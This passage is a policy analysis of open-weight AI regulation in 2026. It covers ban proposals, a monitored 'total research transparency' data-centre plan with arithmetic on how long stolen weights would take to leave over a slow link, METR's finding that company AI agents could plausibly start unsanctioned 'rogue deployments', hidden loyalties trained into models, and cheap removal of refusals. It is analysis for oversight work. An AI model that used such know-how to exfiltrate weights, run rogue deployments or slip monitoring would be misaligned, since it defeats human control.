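But no ban had followed by 5 December, with a little over five weeks of the six months left. The White House's August scheme exempted American open-weight models, although Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that they might face review later if their capabilities jumped. In September, Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In mid-October, Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*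 (2026) found that Washington was relying on narrower measures, such as limits on what government agencies may buy. None of the five headings for recommendations in the House committees' 20 November report proposes a ban, and the first is "Build the American Alternative". Developers kept publishing weights, including those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores as high as Claude Fable 5.1 and so is well above Lambert's line.

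The forecast may have helped to prevent what it predicted. Lambert had urged the companies that benefit from open models to form a coalition, and American developers to release a strong open model. The letter appeared twelve days later, and Amazon's open model, Ergo, followed before the end of the year.

Open-weight models could still face restrictions. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September on a draft law that would let the government block the release of particular models. If it covered open-weight models, officials could block the strongest ones individually without announcing a ban. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve that access on 2 December.

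## Publishing training methods while withholding weights

Large AI developers publish little about how they train their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) scored them out of 100 for disclosure, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition added new questions and companies, which may explain part of the fall. Training data and training compute were among the subjects the companies disclosed least about.

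In Plan A, the AI Futures Project proposes total research transparency, which would confine frontier research to buildings that record it automatically. An ordinary disclosure law would require developers to publish papers and code, but the public would still depend on each company's account of its own work. The project's transparency plan describes the buildings, the records and the rules for releasing information.

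### Research data centres and inference data centres

The plan would split large-scale AI computing between research data centres, which train models and run experiments, and inference data centres, which run finished models for customers. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people obviously want privacy when they talk to a chatbot, so he calls for openness only in research.

Anyone could send any request into an inference data centre, but nothing could leave except answers that the monitoring equipment had verified as the output of an approved model. This would prevent a thief from getting the weights.

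Research data centres are more dangerous, because whoever controlled one could use AI to build better AI very quickly. Technology companies would still own and run them, but several companies would share each campus. American and Chinese auditors would use monitoring devices to make sure that every company's activity went into the logs. AI systems that do AI research would also have to run there, under extra controls.

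Privacy at the inference data centres would depend on the task. For ordinary work, such as legal advice, the operator could keep no record of the conversation, although users would have a full guarantee of this only with models behind the frontier. If someone used an AI to build robots or chipmaking equipment, or to do research relevant to engineered pandemics, the operator would have to log what the AI did. Guards would carry copies of the logs to the research data centres for safety researchers to study.

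A critic of the AI Futures Project, who likes the idea of publishing training methods, thinks the plan offers little privacy. By the critic's count, it allows the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips with guaranteed deletion and up to 100 billion without that guarantee, a ratio of one to a million. Since the plan would also end new advanced open-weight models, people couldn't avoid the monitored machines by running a strong new model themselves. Publishing the training code would not make up for that. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives.

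### Three databases and a slow link

Under the plan, everything that happens in a research data centre would go into a database, and two of these databases would be internal. One of them, the opaque internal database, would hold the weights, some of the training data, some hyperparameters and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it works. No human, including the developer's own staff, could look at it directly.

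The transparent internal database holds the rest: all the code, the prompts people give to AI systems, and the systems' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Researchers physically inside the security boundary can read it, but outsiders can't.

Anyone can use the transparent public database for free. It records all the information that enters or leaves the research data centre, including what researchers do on the machines and what the public asks for. Anyone can also request something from the transparent internal database, and it then moves to the public one. A university group might ask for the code of a new training method. It could also have an AI inside the data centre read thousands of internal documents and write a short report, and only the report would leave.

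All of this has to pass through an outgoing link that carries about one megabyte a second. People would bid for space on it in a continuous auction. The public database would keep a free copy of whatever goes out, so a company that paid to extract a rival's code would be buying it for all its other competitors too. Bidders would tend to wait for someone else to pay, so a government or a charity might have to buy space for material that matters for safety but no company wants enough to pay for.

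The limit works because methods are small and weights are large. A hundred megabytes is enough for a very big body of code, and it would go out in less than two minutes. For a set of weights that fills one terabyte, the time is

10^12 bytes ÷ 10^6 bytes per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

and that assumes the thief has the whole link. Nobody could do this quietly. The thief would have to outbid everyone else for nearly twelve days, and the stolen file would land in a public database. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters would take about 65 days at two bytes per parameter, or 16 days when compressed to half a byte.

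A more careful thief would hide the weights inside ordinary-looking traffic. At 1% of the link's capacity, a terabyte would take a little over three years to send, and at 0.1% it would take about 32. Astral Codex Ten says getting the weights out over the network would take "decades". That is about right for a one-terabyte model if the monitors catch anyone who hides data in more than 0.1% of the traffic. The speed limit alone would not be enough, because a file would have to be larger than 600 terabytes to take twenty years at full speed. Guards would also have to search everyone who leaves, because a one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket.

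A 50-terabyte training dataset would take about nineteen months to send over the slow link, so most large datasets would in practice stay inside the data centre even if nobody classed them as secret. The public would depend on AI systems there to read the data and report on it honestly.

Outsiders could also buy computing time inside a research data centre, which would give them the same access as the developer's own researchers. They could watch the loss curve, which shows how a model's errors shrink during training. They could run experiments on checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training, or train a checkpoint further. They would send in code, and the data centre would run it on the weights and return the results. Neither the outsiders nor the developer's staff would see the weights.

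This is much more than customers of closed models get in 2026, since they mostly see only a finished model's answers. It is less than an open-weight model offers, because users can keep the model, run it in private and use it without paying for each experiment. Somebody would also have to screen the experiments. Otherwise, someone could train a checkpoint to stop refusing and ask it how to make a virus more contagious, and the answer would go into a public database.

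### Total transparency and its alternatives

The AI Futures Project sets three conditions for any version of the scheme. The United States and China must be able to verify each other's compliance without relying on trust, the weights must be safe from hostile governments, and the public must keep its access to frontier models. The project considers this access perhaps the most important form of transparency, because people learn more about a model by using it than by reading test results. It compares four arrangements, the last of which is part of Plan S.

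| | Total research transparency | Filtered transparency | Algorithmic security | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the research | Nearly everyone | Researchers and auditors inside; the public may get redacted reports | Only researchers and auditors who stay inside | Nobody does large-scale research |
| What leaves the research site | Code, documents and results; weights go only to inference data centres | Redacted reports, researchers, and weights for inference data centres | Only weights for inference data centres | Nothing |
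| Secrecy of methods against a powerful state | None | Partial, depending on the redactions | Possible | No new methods to protect |
| New training runs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public debate about safety | Very well informed | Depends on the redactions | Uninformed | No new models to debate |

Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside the boundary but go home knowing the methods. The project expects most leaks to happen this way and guesses that nearly half of all algorithmic progress would get out. The auditors' reports could disclose almost everything or almost nothing, so two governments could both adopt "filtered transparency" and tell their citizens very different amounts.

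Under algorithmic security, the researchers could not leave or communicate with anyone outside. The auditors would have to stay inside too, and everyone else would have to trust them, because too little information would get out for anyone to check their work.

According to the project, publishing training methods helps covert AI projects, while secrecy leads to bad regulation because few people can criticise it. The project recommends total transparency on the grounds that bad regulation is the greater danger. Someone who worries more about covert projects could accept the rest of its analysis and still prefer more secrecy.

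A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement gave a reason to start with filtered rather than total transparency that holds whichever danger is greater. A government can always publish more later, but nobody can take back a published method. This seems right, but it would mean that the public knew least in the early years, when officials were writing the rules.

Another commenter wanted to let only researchers with security clearances learn about advanced methods, and to make spreading them a serious crime. An AI Futures Project author replied that such limits on speech would probably make the public worse at judging AI risks and developers' safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe enough to build or use. The author was still open to stricter rules if there was political will and someone found a way to reduce the harm.

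### The reasons for disclosure

The project's main reason for publishing methods is to improve regulation. Under a US–China deal, officials would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous and which methods to forbid. For example, they might have to decide whether to allow a company's new design that is more powerful because it learns from less data, but is also easier for humans to understand. Currently, the only experts with the latest evidence work for the companies that officials are trying to regulate.

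Officials could show the evidence privately to academics and rival companies. Rivals have good reason to report a competitor's recklessness, but they share its interest in avoiding rules for the whole industry. If the evidence were public, anyone could write an analysis of a model or a method, and courts could use that analysis to judge whether a regulator had treated a company fairly.

Publication would also make cheating harder. A country hiding a forbidden training run in a monitored research data centre would have to fool everyone who might examine the public logs, rather than only a small team of overworked auditors, and it would not know what those readers would look for. Publication would not help detect a covert project outside the monitored sites, because the project would not appear in the logs.

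More companies could reach the frontier, because those behind would get the leaders' methods for free and slower progress would give them time to catch up. They would still need the chips. The project hopes this would keep any one company or government from controlling all the best AI systems. The leaders would lose much of their reason to invent new methods, which the project counts as a benefit.

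Finally, disclosure could expose hidden loyalties. A company chooses its model's values during training, so it could secretly train the model to favour its owners, a political party or a government. In the project's view, xAI and Google appear to have put hidden agendas into their models on occasion, and people noticed only because the cases were so blatant. If a public record covered every step of training, a company that misdescribed its model's values would leave evidence. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo compares such a record to the list of ingredients on food.

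The project acknowledges two drawbacks besides leaks. Companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, since they could not hide the results. The leading companies and much of the US executive branch would also probably oppose the scheme, because it would give valuable secrets to their rivals.

### The argument over "open source"

The AI Futures Project has described the present situation as closer to banning open source and Plan A as closer to mandating it. Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, called this misleading. He pointed out that the plan would ban open weights and looks permissive only because it forces developers to publish their algorithms. He also thinks the public should care less about algorithms than it once did, because computing power has mattered relatively more since about 2018. Even if computing power does matter more, someone who wants to check a model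 for hidden loyalties still needs to know how the developer trained it.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that the key benefit of open-source software is that users can audit the code for back doors instead of having to trust the maker. Training code and data are much easier to read than weights, which are "(for now) an uninterpretable pile of numbers". On this view, a user who fears a hidden agenda would learn more from total research transparency than from a copy of the model. The response adds that open weights are easier to abuse, since stripping the refusals from a finished model takes far less computing power than training a new one from published code.

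One of the authors weakened this answer in the discussion below it. Total research transparency would reveal nearly all the code but only some of the training data, the author wrote, and most of the data would stay in the opaque database. Only AI systems could audit that part. The author conceded that the paragraph about auditing was "somewhat misleading". This is a serious gap, because a developer could in principle plant a loyalty with a small set of training examples and leave the code untouched. An AI auditor might find those examples, but then users would have to trust the auditor. (Commenters also disputed whether code and data are better for auditing than weights in the first place.)

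Krier's argument about the label is stronger. Open-source software lets people read, run, change and share a program. Under Plan A, people could read most of the training recipe and pay to experiment on the model, but they could never have a copy. The project's answer addresses the benefit it considers most important, but not the one that matters to people who want to run a model privately or keep it after a supplier withdraws it.

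It may be more useful to consider the openness of each component separately than to use a single label. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) do this in a law review article for compute, data, source code, weights and system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). Plan A would open the code, part of the data and probably the system prompts. It would also let anyone rent research computers, which even the developers of open-weight models don't usually offer. The weights would stay as closed as those of Claude or GPT are in 2026.

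### What METR could not ask

The main alternative to publication is to let independent experts see the secrets and report on them. METR, a research organisation that assesses the dangers of frontier models, did this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

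Ajeya Cotra, who ran the exercise, found the secrecy very limiting. METR had to work out the structure of its argument in advance, and each question needed an obvious connection to the risk that AI systems would act against their developers' wishes. METR could ask whether any model reasoned in "neuralese", streams of numbers that people can't read (all four companies said no), but it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors.

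Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers before METR received them. For months, only a very small group within METR could see and discuss all the information. In a related exercise, a single employee spent three weeks testing a company's defences from the inside and had to avoid revealing anything to a manager. Once Cotra's team could talk to more people, many new considerations came up. That is only one case, but it supports the AI Futures Project's claim that a wider circle of experts notices things a small one misses.

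METR openly acknowledges other limits. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. The companies could remove or anonymise private details, and METR noted such changes only if it judged the missing material highly relevant. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions but says it depends on good relations with the companies, which is an awkward position for an auditor.

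The terms have varied since then. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older arrangement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But there may have been less to remove, because the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report.

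METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that there had been redactions and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss.

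The same investigation produced METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders who want to know which of them was right about the threshold can't repeat METR's work without the private data. Total research transparency would remove Anthropic's reason for the redactions, because its competitors would already have the information. Anthropic would also lose whatever advantage that information gave it.

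### Auditors as the fallback

Some details should probably stay private under any system. Publishing a company's security weaknesses helps attackers, and outsiders may misread technical evidence that a trained auditor would understand. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, values such auditors but thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Accountants can audit a company because there are settled rules for what its accounts should contain, but there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A good score on a safety test may mean only that the model learned to do well on such tests. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that scientists can work out what the rules should be.

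She still expects the world to end up with a system of outside auditors that is weaker than total transparency, and describes METR's job as making the prototype. She is especially hopeful about assessors who work inside the companies. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* sets out three questions for developers to answer with evidence. The first is what incidents they have had and whether training may be hiding worse behaviour. The second is whether an internal AI agent could do serious harm without getting caught, and the third is how much AI is speeding up their research. Companies could answer all three without publishing their methods.

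The AI Futures Project doesn't expect to get its first choice. It puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours. Kokotajlo discussed on a Lawfare podcast why he had already changed his estimate, so the range may be out of date. The chance of total research transparency must be lower, because something like Plan A could happen without it. In the discussion of *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one author wrote that total transparency is "NOT a load bearing part of Plan A" and that weaker forms would also fit.

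That author was replying to a commenter who doubted that companies or states would ever give up such valuable secrets. The commenter suggested that developers instead reveal only some of their research but release some weights to universities and independent researchers. Governments could also settle on a worse bargain, in which they adopt the plan's restrictions on weights, which closed developers can accept, but replace public disclosure with heavily redacted reports. The public would then lose new open-weight models and get very little in return.

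## Rules that test or limit open releases without banning them

A government that wants neither a ban after a set date nor unrestricted release can require safety tests, limit who may download a model, or offer companies incentives to publish safe models. Each rule needs a trigger, somebody to make the decision, and a consequence for models that fail, though most proposals are vague about the consequence.

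### Monitoring first

In 2023 US President Biden gave the Commerce Department until July 2024 to study open models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) did the study and concluded that there was no need yet to restrict companies from making key parts of powerful AI systems widely available (Fortune, 2024). It wanted the government to collect and assess evidence about open models, and to restrict releases only if the evidence justified it.

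This approach didn't require anyone to submit a model, so no model could fail. Officials would usually discover that an open model was dangerous after its release, when they could restrict only the next one. They could get some warning by studying closed models, since open ones tend to catch up within a year.

The Trump administration then encouraged open models, citing their "geostrategic value" in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 (Semafor, *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns*, 2025). When Kimi K3 came out a year later, the government still had no public threshold for acting against an open model, and it considered trade measures instead. According to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting, senior officials debated sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with Chinese makers of open models, but backed off after an outcry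 from Silicon Valley. Axios reports that in 2025 the administration had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. All these measures targeted Chinese models or their makers, so none would have stopped a dangerous American model.

The White House's August 2026 testing scheme depends on a model's capability, but only in hacking. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that it covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills. According to Fortune (2026), developers can hand over these models for up to 30 days before release, and officials from several parts of the administration review them. The scheme is voluntary, but executives told Ramkumar that skipping it would be risky.

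### Amodei's tests for every capable model

In late July 2026, Anthropic published a statement in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described two fears. His greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than America's and use it for military dominance or repression. He writes that open weights are irrelevant to this fear, because the most dangerous model might be trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security services. His second fear is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may well make these risks worse. He worries that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while the defence could take years.

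He still opposes a ban, for two reasons. The first is that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so forbidding those businesses to use Chinese models would mostly protect companies like his from competition. That is a good objection to the ban Washington was discussing, but not to a worldwide ban on releases, which would keep new weights from attackers too. His second reason, which does apply to a release ban, is that tests should determine whether an open model is too dangerous, and nobody should decide this in advance.

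Amodei asks for three measures:

- tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China;
- action against large-scale distillation, which he says brings Chinese models to within a few months of American ones;
- mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, covering cyberattacks, biology and alignment.

Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt from the tests. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree because it also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. The statement doesn't say who would run the tests, what result would count as a failure or what would happen after one. But in June Anthropic had called for a law letting the government block unsafe models, so a model that failed would presumably stay unpublished until its developer fixed it.

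On the technology site Techdirt (2026), Masnick argued that Amodei opposed a ban in name only, because his conditions would remove whatever makes good open models possible. He reasoned that if tests catch dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, also cracking down on distillation would add nothing to safety and would only hurt cheaper competitors. He also expects mandatory testing to become expensive paperwork that only the largest companies can manage. Fortune (2026) reported in August that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, had similarly accused Amodei of "regulatory capture".

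Masnick's argument about distillation works against Amodei's second fear but not his first. A test before public release does nothing about a model that an army keeps for itself, and Amodei offers the crackdown mainly as a way to slow China down. But Masnick is probably right about the effect on open models. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee also concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If they are right, a successful crackdown would leave the best open-weight models further behind, which is also what a ban would do. (Masnick thought the claim that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from Fable 5 seemed somewhat exaggerated. Several people told him they didn't see how that was possible, since Fable 5 had come out so recently.)

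Whether testing amounts to a ban, as critics charge, depends on how testers treat safeguards. Suppose an open and a closed model can produce the same information about viruses, and both are trained to refuse requests for it. To measure what the public could do with the open model, testers have to remove its refusals first. They can test the closed model with its refusals and monitoring in place. The closed model could then pass while the open one failed, even though the same rule applies to both. This puts open developers at a disadvantage, but it reflects a difference in what users can do with the two models.

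### Tiers and zones

Both the Centre for Future Generations and Toh and Jain propose tiers. The advantage is that a model judged too risky to release to everyone can still go to some people. Toh and Jain would have a regulator assign the tier.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, give the decision to the developer. Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.AI, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu. It came out in November and divides models into three zones:

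- In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone strips the safeguards, and the developer publishes the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the developer restricts the release or carries it out in stages. It might begin with vetted researchers, or sell access through its own service while it decides about the weights.
- In the red zone, the developer suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again.

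To choose a zone, the developer considers what the model could do in the wrong hands, who might misuse it, where people would run it, and how well society could withstand the harm. A release is too dangerous when the first three factors together outweigh society's ability to withstand the harm. A model that is too dangerous one year could therefore be acceptable the next, for example if companies that make DNA to order had begun screening for dangerous sequences. Tse and colleagues offer no formula and recommend an overall judgment.

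They call for stricter tests, in which the developer attacks its own model, by training it further on harmful material or editing its weights, and then measures the most dangerous version it can produce. The developer should assume that well-resourced attackers will do the same. Ordinary users don't need those skills, because one expert team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for everybody. Open models should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than closed ones.

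Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through Z.AI's service, and the company published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. This gives defenders a head start, but publishing the weights still can't be undone. In September, an American developer compared the hacking skills of a Zhipu model to those of an early Mythos. If that model was GLM-5.3, the company had used its own process to clear a model that many American officials would have wanted to stop.

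The main weakness of leaving the decision to developers is that they have commercial reasons to release. A company that has spent heavily on a model and wants customers to adopt it has to decide by "holistic judgment" whether to hold it back, knowing that a competitor may publish something similar. The framework recommends outside audits for the most capable releases, but an auditor couldn't overrule the company.

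### The safe harbour

The leading American companies have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, meaning legal protection for cooperating on security threats such as distillation. To encourage more open releases, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) proposes granting it only if the companies publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each version has passed an independent risk evaluation.

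The argument for regular American releases is that developers pick Chinese models partly because American releases are too occasional to plan around. Regular releases would also lower prices, because any company with servers can offer an open model and competition pushes the price toward the cost of computing.

This rule is the furthest of these from a ban, because it makes companies publish models they would rather keep. The duty to publish doesn't cover a model that fails its evaluation, so a company that wants the legal protection but doesn't want to give away a model would be better off if the model failed, and it could skip the work needed to make it pass. Congress could deal with this by requiring the company to publish a safer model instead. The bargain also doesn't bind companies that don't want the protection, including every Chinese developer.

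### A cap at the Chinese level

Reflection AI, an American maker of open models heavily backed by Nvidia, has told the Trump administration that open models deserve less stringent rules because they are less advanced than closed ones, according to The Information's *Salesforce Employees Worry Over Anthropic's Invasion of Slack*. Semafor reports that companies like Reflection pitched the administration on a new framework for open models.

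A hypothetical rule based on that argument would let American developers publish weights only for models no stronger than the best Chinese open-weight model. Such a model shouldn't add much danger, because one at least as strong is already available for free. In December 2026 the cap would have been 337, the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the index that Raschka uses. The rule would have allowed Amazon's Ergo, at 323, but a company with a model as strong as Claude Fable 5.2, at 368, would have had to keep it closed.

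Chinese companies would set the American limit, which would rise whenever they published a better model. British government researchers found that Chinese companies have been catching up on hacking tasks. Duncan reports in *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* that the lag behind American models was six to ten months in 2025 and four to seven in mid-2026. If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing weights, the limit would stop rising and become a dated ban on American releases. Until then, American open models could never be the best available, which would defeat the purpose for anyone who wants them to replace Chinese ones.

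A cap based on a general score would also miss models that are unusually good at one dangerous task. Officials could set a separate cap for biology, but they would then have to test both the American model and the Chinese one.

### One dangerous model under each rule

Suppose an American startup finishes an open-weight model in January 2027. It scores 330, which is near the frontier but below Kimi K3.1 Pro, still the best Chinese open model. It is mediocre at hacking and refuses to discuss biological weapons. But when testers train it to stop refusing, it gives better help with engineering a virus than any public model. The startup has never asked for antitrust protection.

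| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA's monitoring | Evidence of danger | The federal government | Published, though later models may face limits |
| White House scheme | Top hacking skills in a closed American model | Officials review, but the company can decline | Published without a test |
| Amodei's tests | High capability, open or closed | Unstated, presumably a government | Held back until the startup fixes it |
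| Toh and Jain's tiers | A rating of capability, autonomy, stakes and safety | A regulator | Vetted organisations use it through a monitored service |
| Tse and colleagues' zones | Risk after an attack on the safeguards | The startup | Suspended, if the startup follows the framework |
| Manhattan Institute's safe harbour | A request for antitrust protection | Independent evaluators | No duty to publish, but the startup may do so anyway |
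| Hypothetical Chinese-level cap | A score above the best Chinese open model | Officials who compare scores | Published |
| Dated ban from 1 January 2027 | Frontier capability and a release after the date | Lawmakers, in advance | Weights never published |

The White House scheme and the cap would both allow the model's release, because neither covers biology. Amodei's tests and the dated ban would both block it, but under Amodei's rule the startup could remove the model's knowledge of virology, retake the test and publish. Under the ban, even the repaired model would have to stay closed, so the startup would gain nothing from learning how to make open weights safer.

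If the startup had finished the same model in December 2026, the ban would have let it publish without any test. The ban also wouldn't cover a small model trained only for biology if the law defined the frontier by general capability or training compute. Amodei's exemption for less capable models could apply to it too.

The ban does better when tests are unreliable. Imagine that testers catch nine dangerous models out of ten, and that developers submit ten dangerous models over a few years. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

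1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

and one may be enough, since anybody can copy it. With tests that catch 99 out of 100, the chance falls to about 10%. These numbers are only illustrations, as nobody knows the real error rate. But they explain why someone could support testing for closed models, where a developer can correct a mistake by switching the model off, and still want a ban for open ones.

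## How much danger open weights add

A test may show that a model would help someone engineer a virus, but publishing the weights adds danger only if that person could not get equally good help elsewhere. Researchers call the added danger marginal risk. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes it as a central concept in the way developers analyse releases. It amounts to a subtraction:

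marginal risk = expected harm if the weights come out − expected harm if they don't

The second term covers everything an attacker could use instead, including textbooks, search engines, closed models and the open models already online.

Both sides need to know how much danger a new open model adds. If supporters of a ban show that the model can write working attacks, they still haven't shown that a ban would have stopped any of them, because the attackers might have used an earlier open model. Opponents often say that the dangerous information is available elsewhere. If so, the model also helps defenders less, because they can use those other sources too.

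Zhang warns that people can't compare marginal risks without agreeing on a baseline, which is often hard. Suppose each new open model gives attackers 10% more help than the one before. A regulator who compares each model only with its predecessor would approve them all, and after ten releases attackers would have 1.1^10 ≈ 2.6 times as much help as at the start. For a ban with a cut-off date, the sensible baseline is the best exempt model, because attackers would still have it under the ban.

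Closed models are an awkward baseline for measuring the danger open weights add, because an open model of equal ability still adds whatever harm the closed model's controls were preventing.

### The lag on hacking

The evidence is best for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AISI in July 2026, estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest suited someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest would normally need a specialist with ten years in the field. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

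The testers also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had been behind the frontier in hacking even when it was new. DeepSeek's model was therefore more than seven months behind the frontier on long attacks.

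The open models were much cheaper to run. A full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $85, an attacker could make one attempt with Opus or about 70 with the weaker DeepSeek model. Comparing the models only on skill leaves out this difference in the number of attempts.

No defenders monitored AISI's simulated networks, so a model that succeeded there could still fail against a well-run bank. The testers also made no special effort to get the open models to perform at their best, so the results probably understate those models' abilities a little. The lag they measured doesn't show whether open models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the two closed models that made unusually large jumps in April.

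In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives it a score of 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But it never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker likes on the target. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten tries, while the two most reliable closed models finished six and seven times. The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for this comparison. They did not need to do this for Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

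Other testers also found that open models trail the best closed ones. The security company Irregular has a set of long hacking scenarios on which every publicly tested model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began solving some in early 2026. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the open model Kimi K3 now solves some too, though the best closed models remain clearly more reliable. A Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, puts open models about 5.7 months behind. It also finds that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Since the lag is about one doubling period, the best open model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed one can.

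Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than at other things, but Moonshot soon had a model that was much better at it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised the possibility that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from American models, which might explain the weakness. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, and three months later a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 90.5%.

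### gpt-oss and the evidence on biology

The best-known attempt to measure an open model's marginal risk before its release is OpenAI's, from August 2025. The company delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for extra safety tests, in which its staff trained the model to be as harmful as they could in biology and hacking. According to Zhang, gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The top scores were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

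According to the Centre for Future Generations, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss after deciding that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than models people could already use. Zhang reports that the company also found the release could add some new capability in biology. These accounts are compatible because gpt-oss was only a small step up from the previous open models, though those were already close to expert level on the biology test. The same results would have shown a much larger marginal risk if the baseline had been the internet of 2022.

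The finding is now out of date, because closed models have improved a lot since. UK AISI finds that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, biologists who tried a newer closed model from OpenAI found that it gave real help even to experts, though it still needed human judgment. When they used it without the safeguards OpenAI runs around it, the model sometimes gave hazardous information they hadn't asked for, such as which mutations might make a virus more likely to cause a pandemic.

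According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards of this kind in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a new model would help novices make biological weapons. An open model of equal ability would have no such safeguards, or would have ones that any user could remove.

It is hard to say whether the open models of late 2026 have reached that point. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing a deliberately corrupted version before release. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without reporting comparable tests. The British and American institutes' joint test of Kimi K3 covered only hacking, and AISI cautions against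 applying its hacking results to other fields. An open model could be four months behind the best closed models in hacking and ten months behind in virology, or the reverse.

### Safeguards that users can remove

Removing a model's refusals is cheap. It cost less than $200 for Llama 2, and most people who want a model without refusals can download one. The Centre for Future Generations reports that hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss have appeared since its release.

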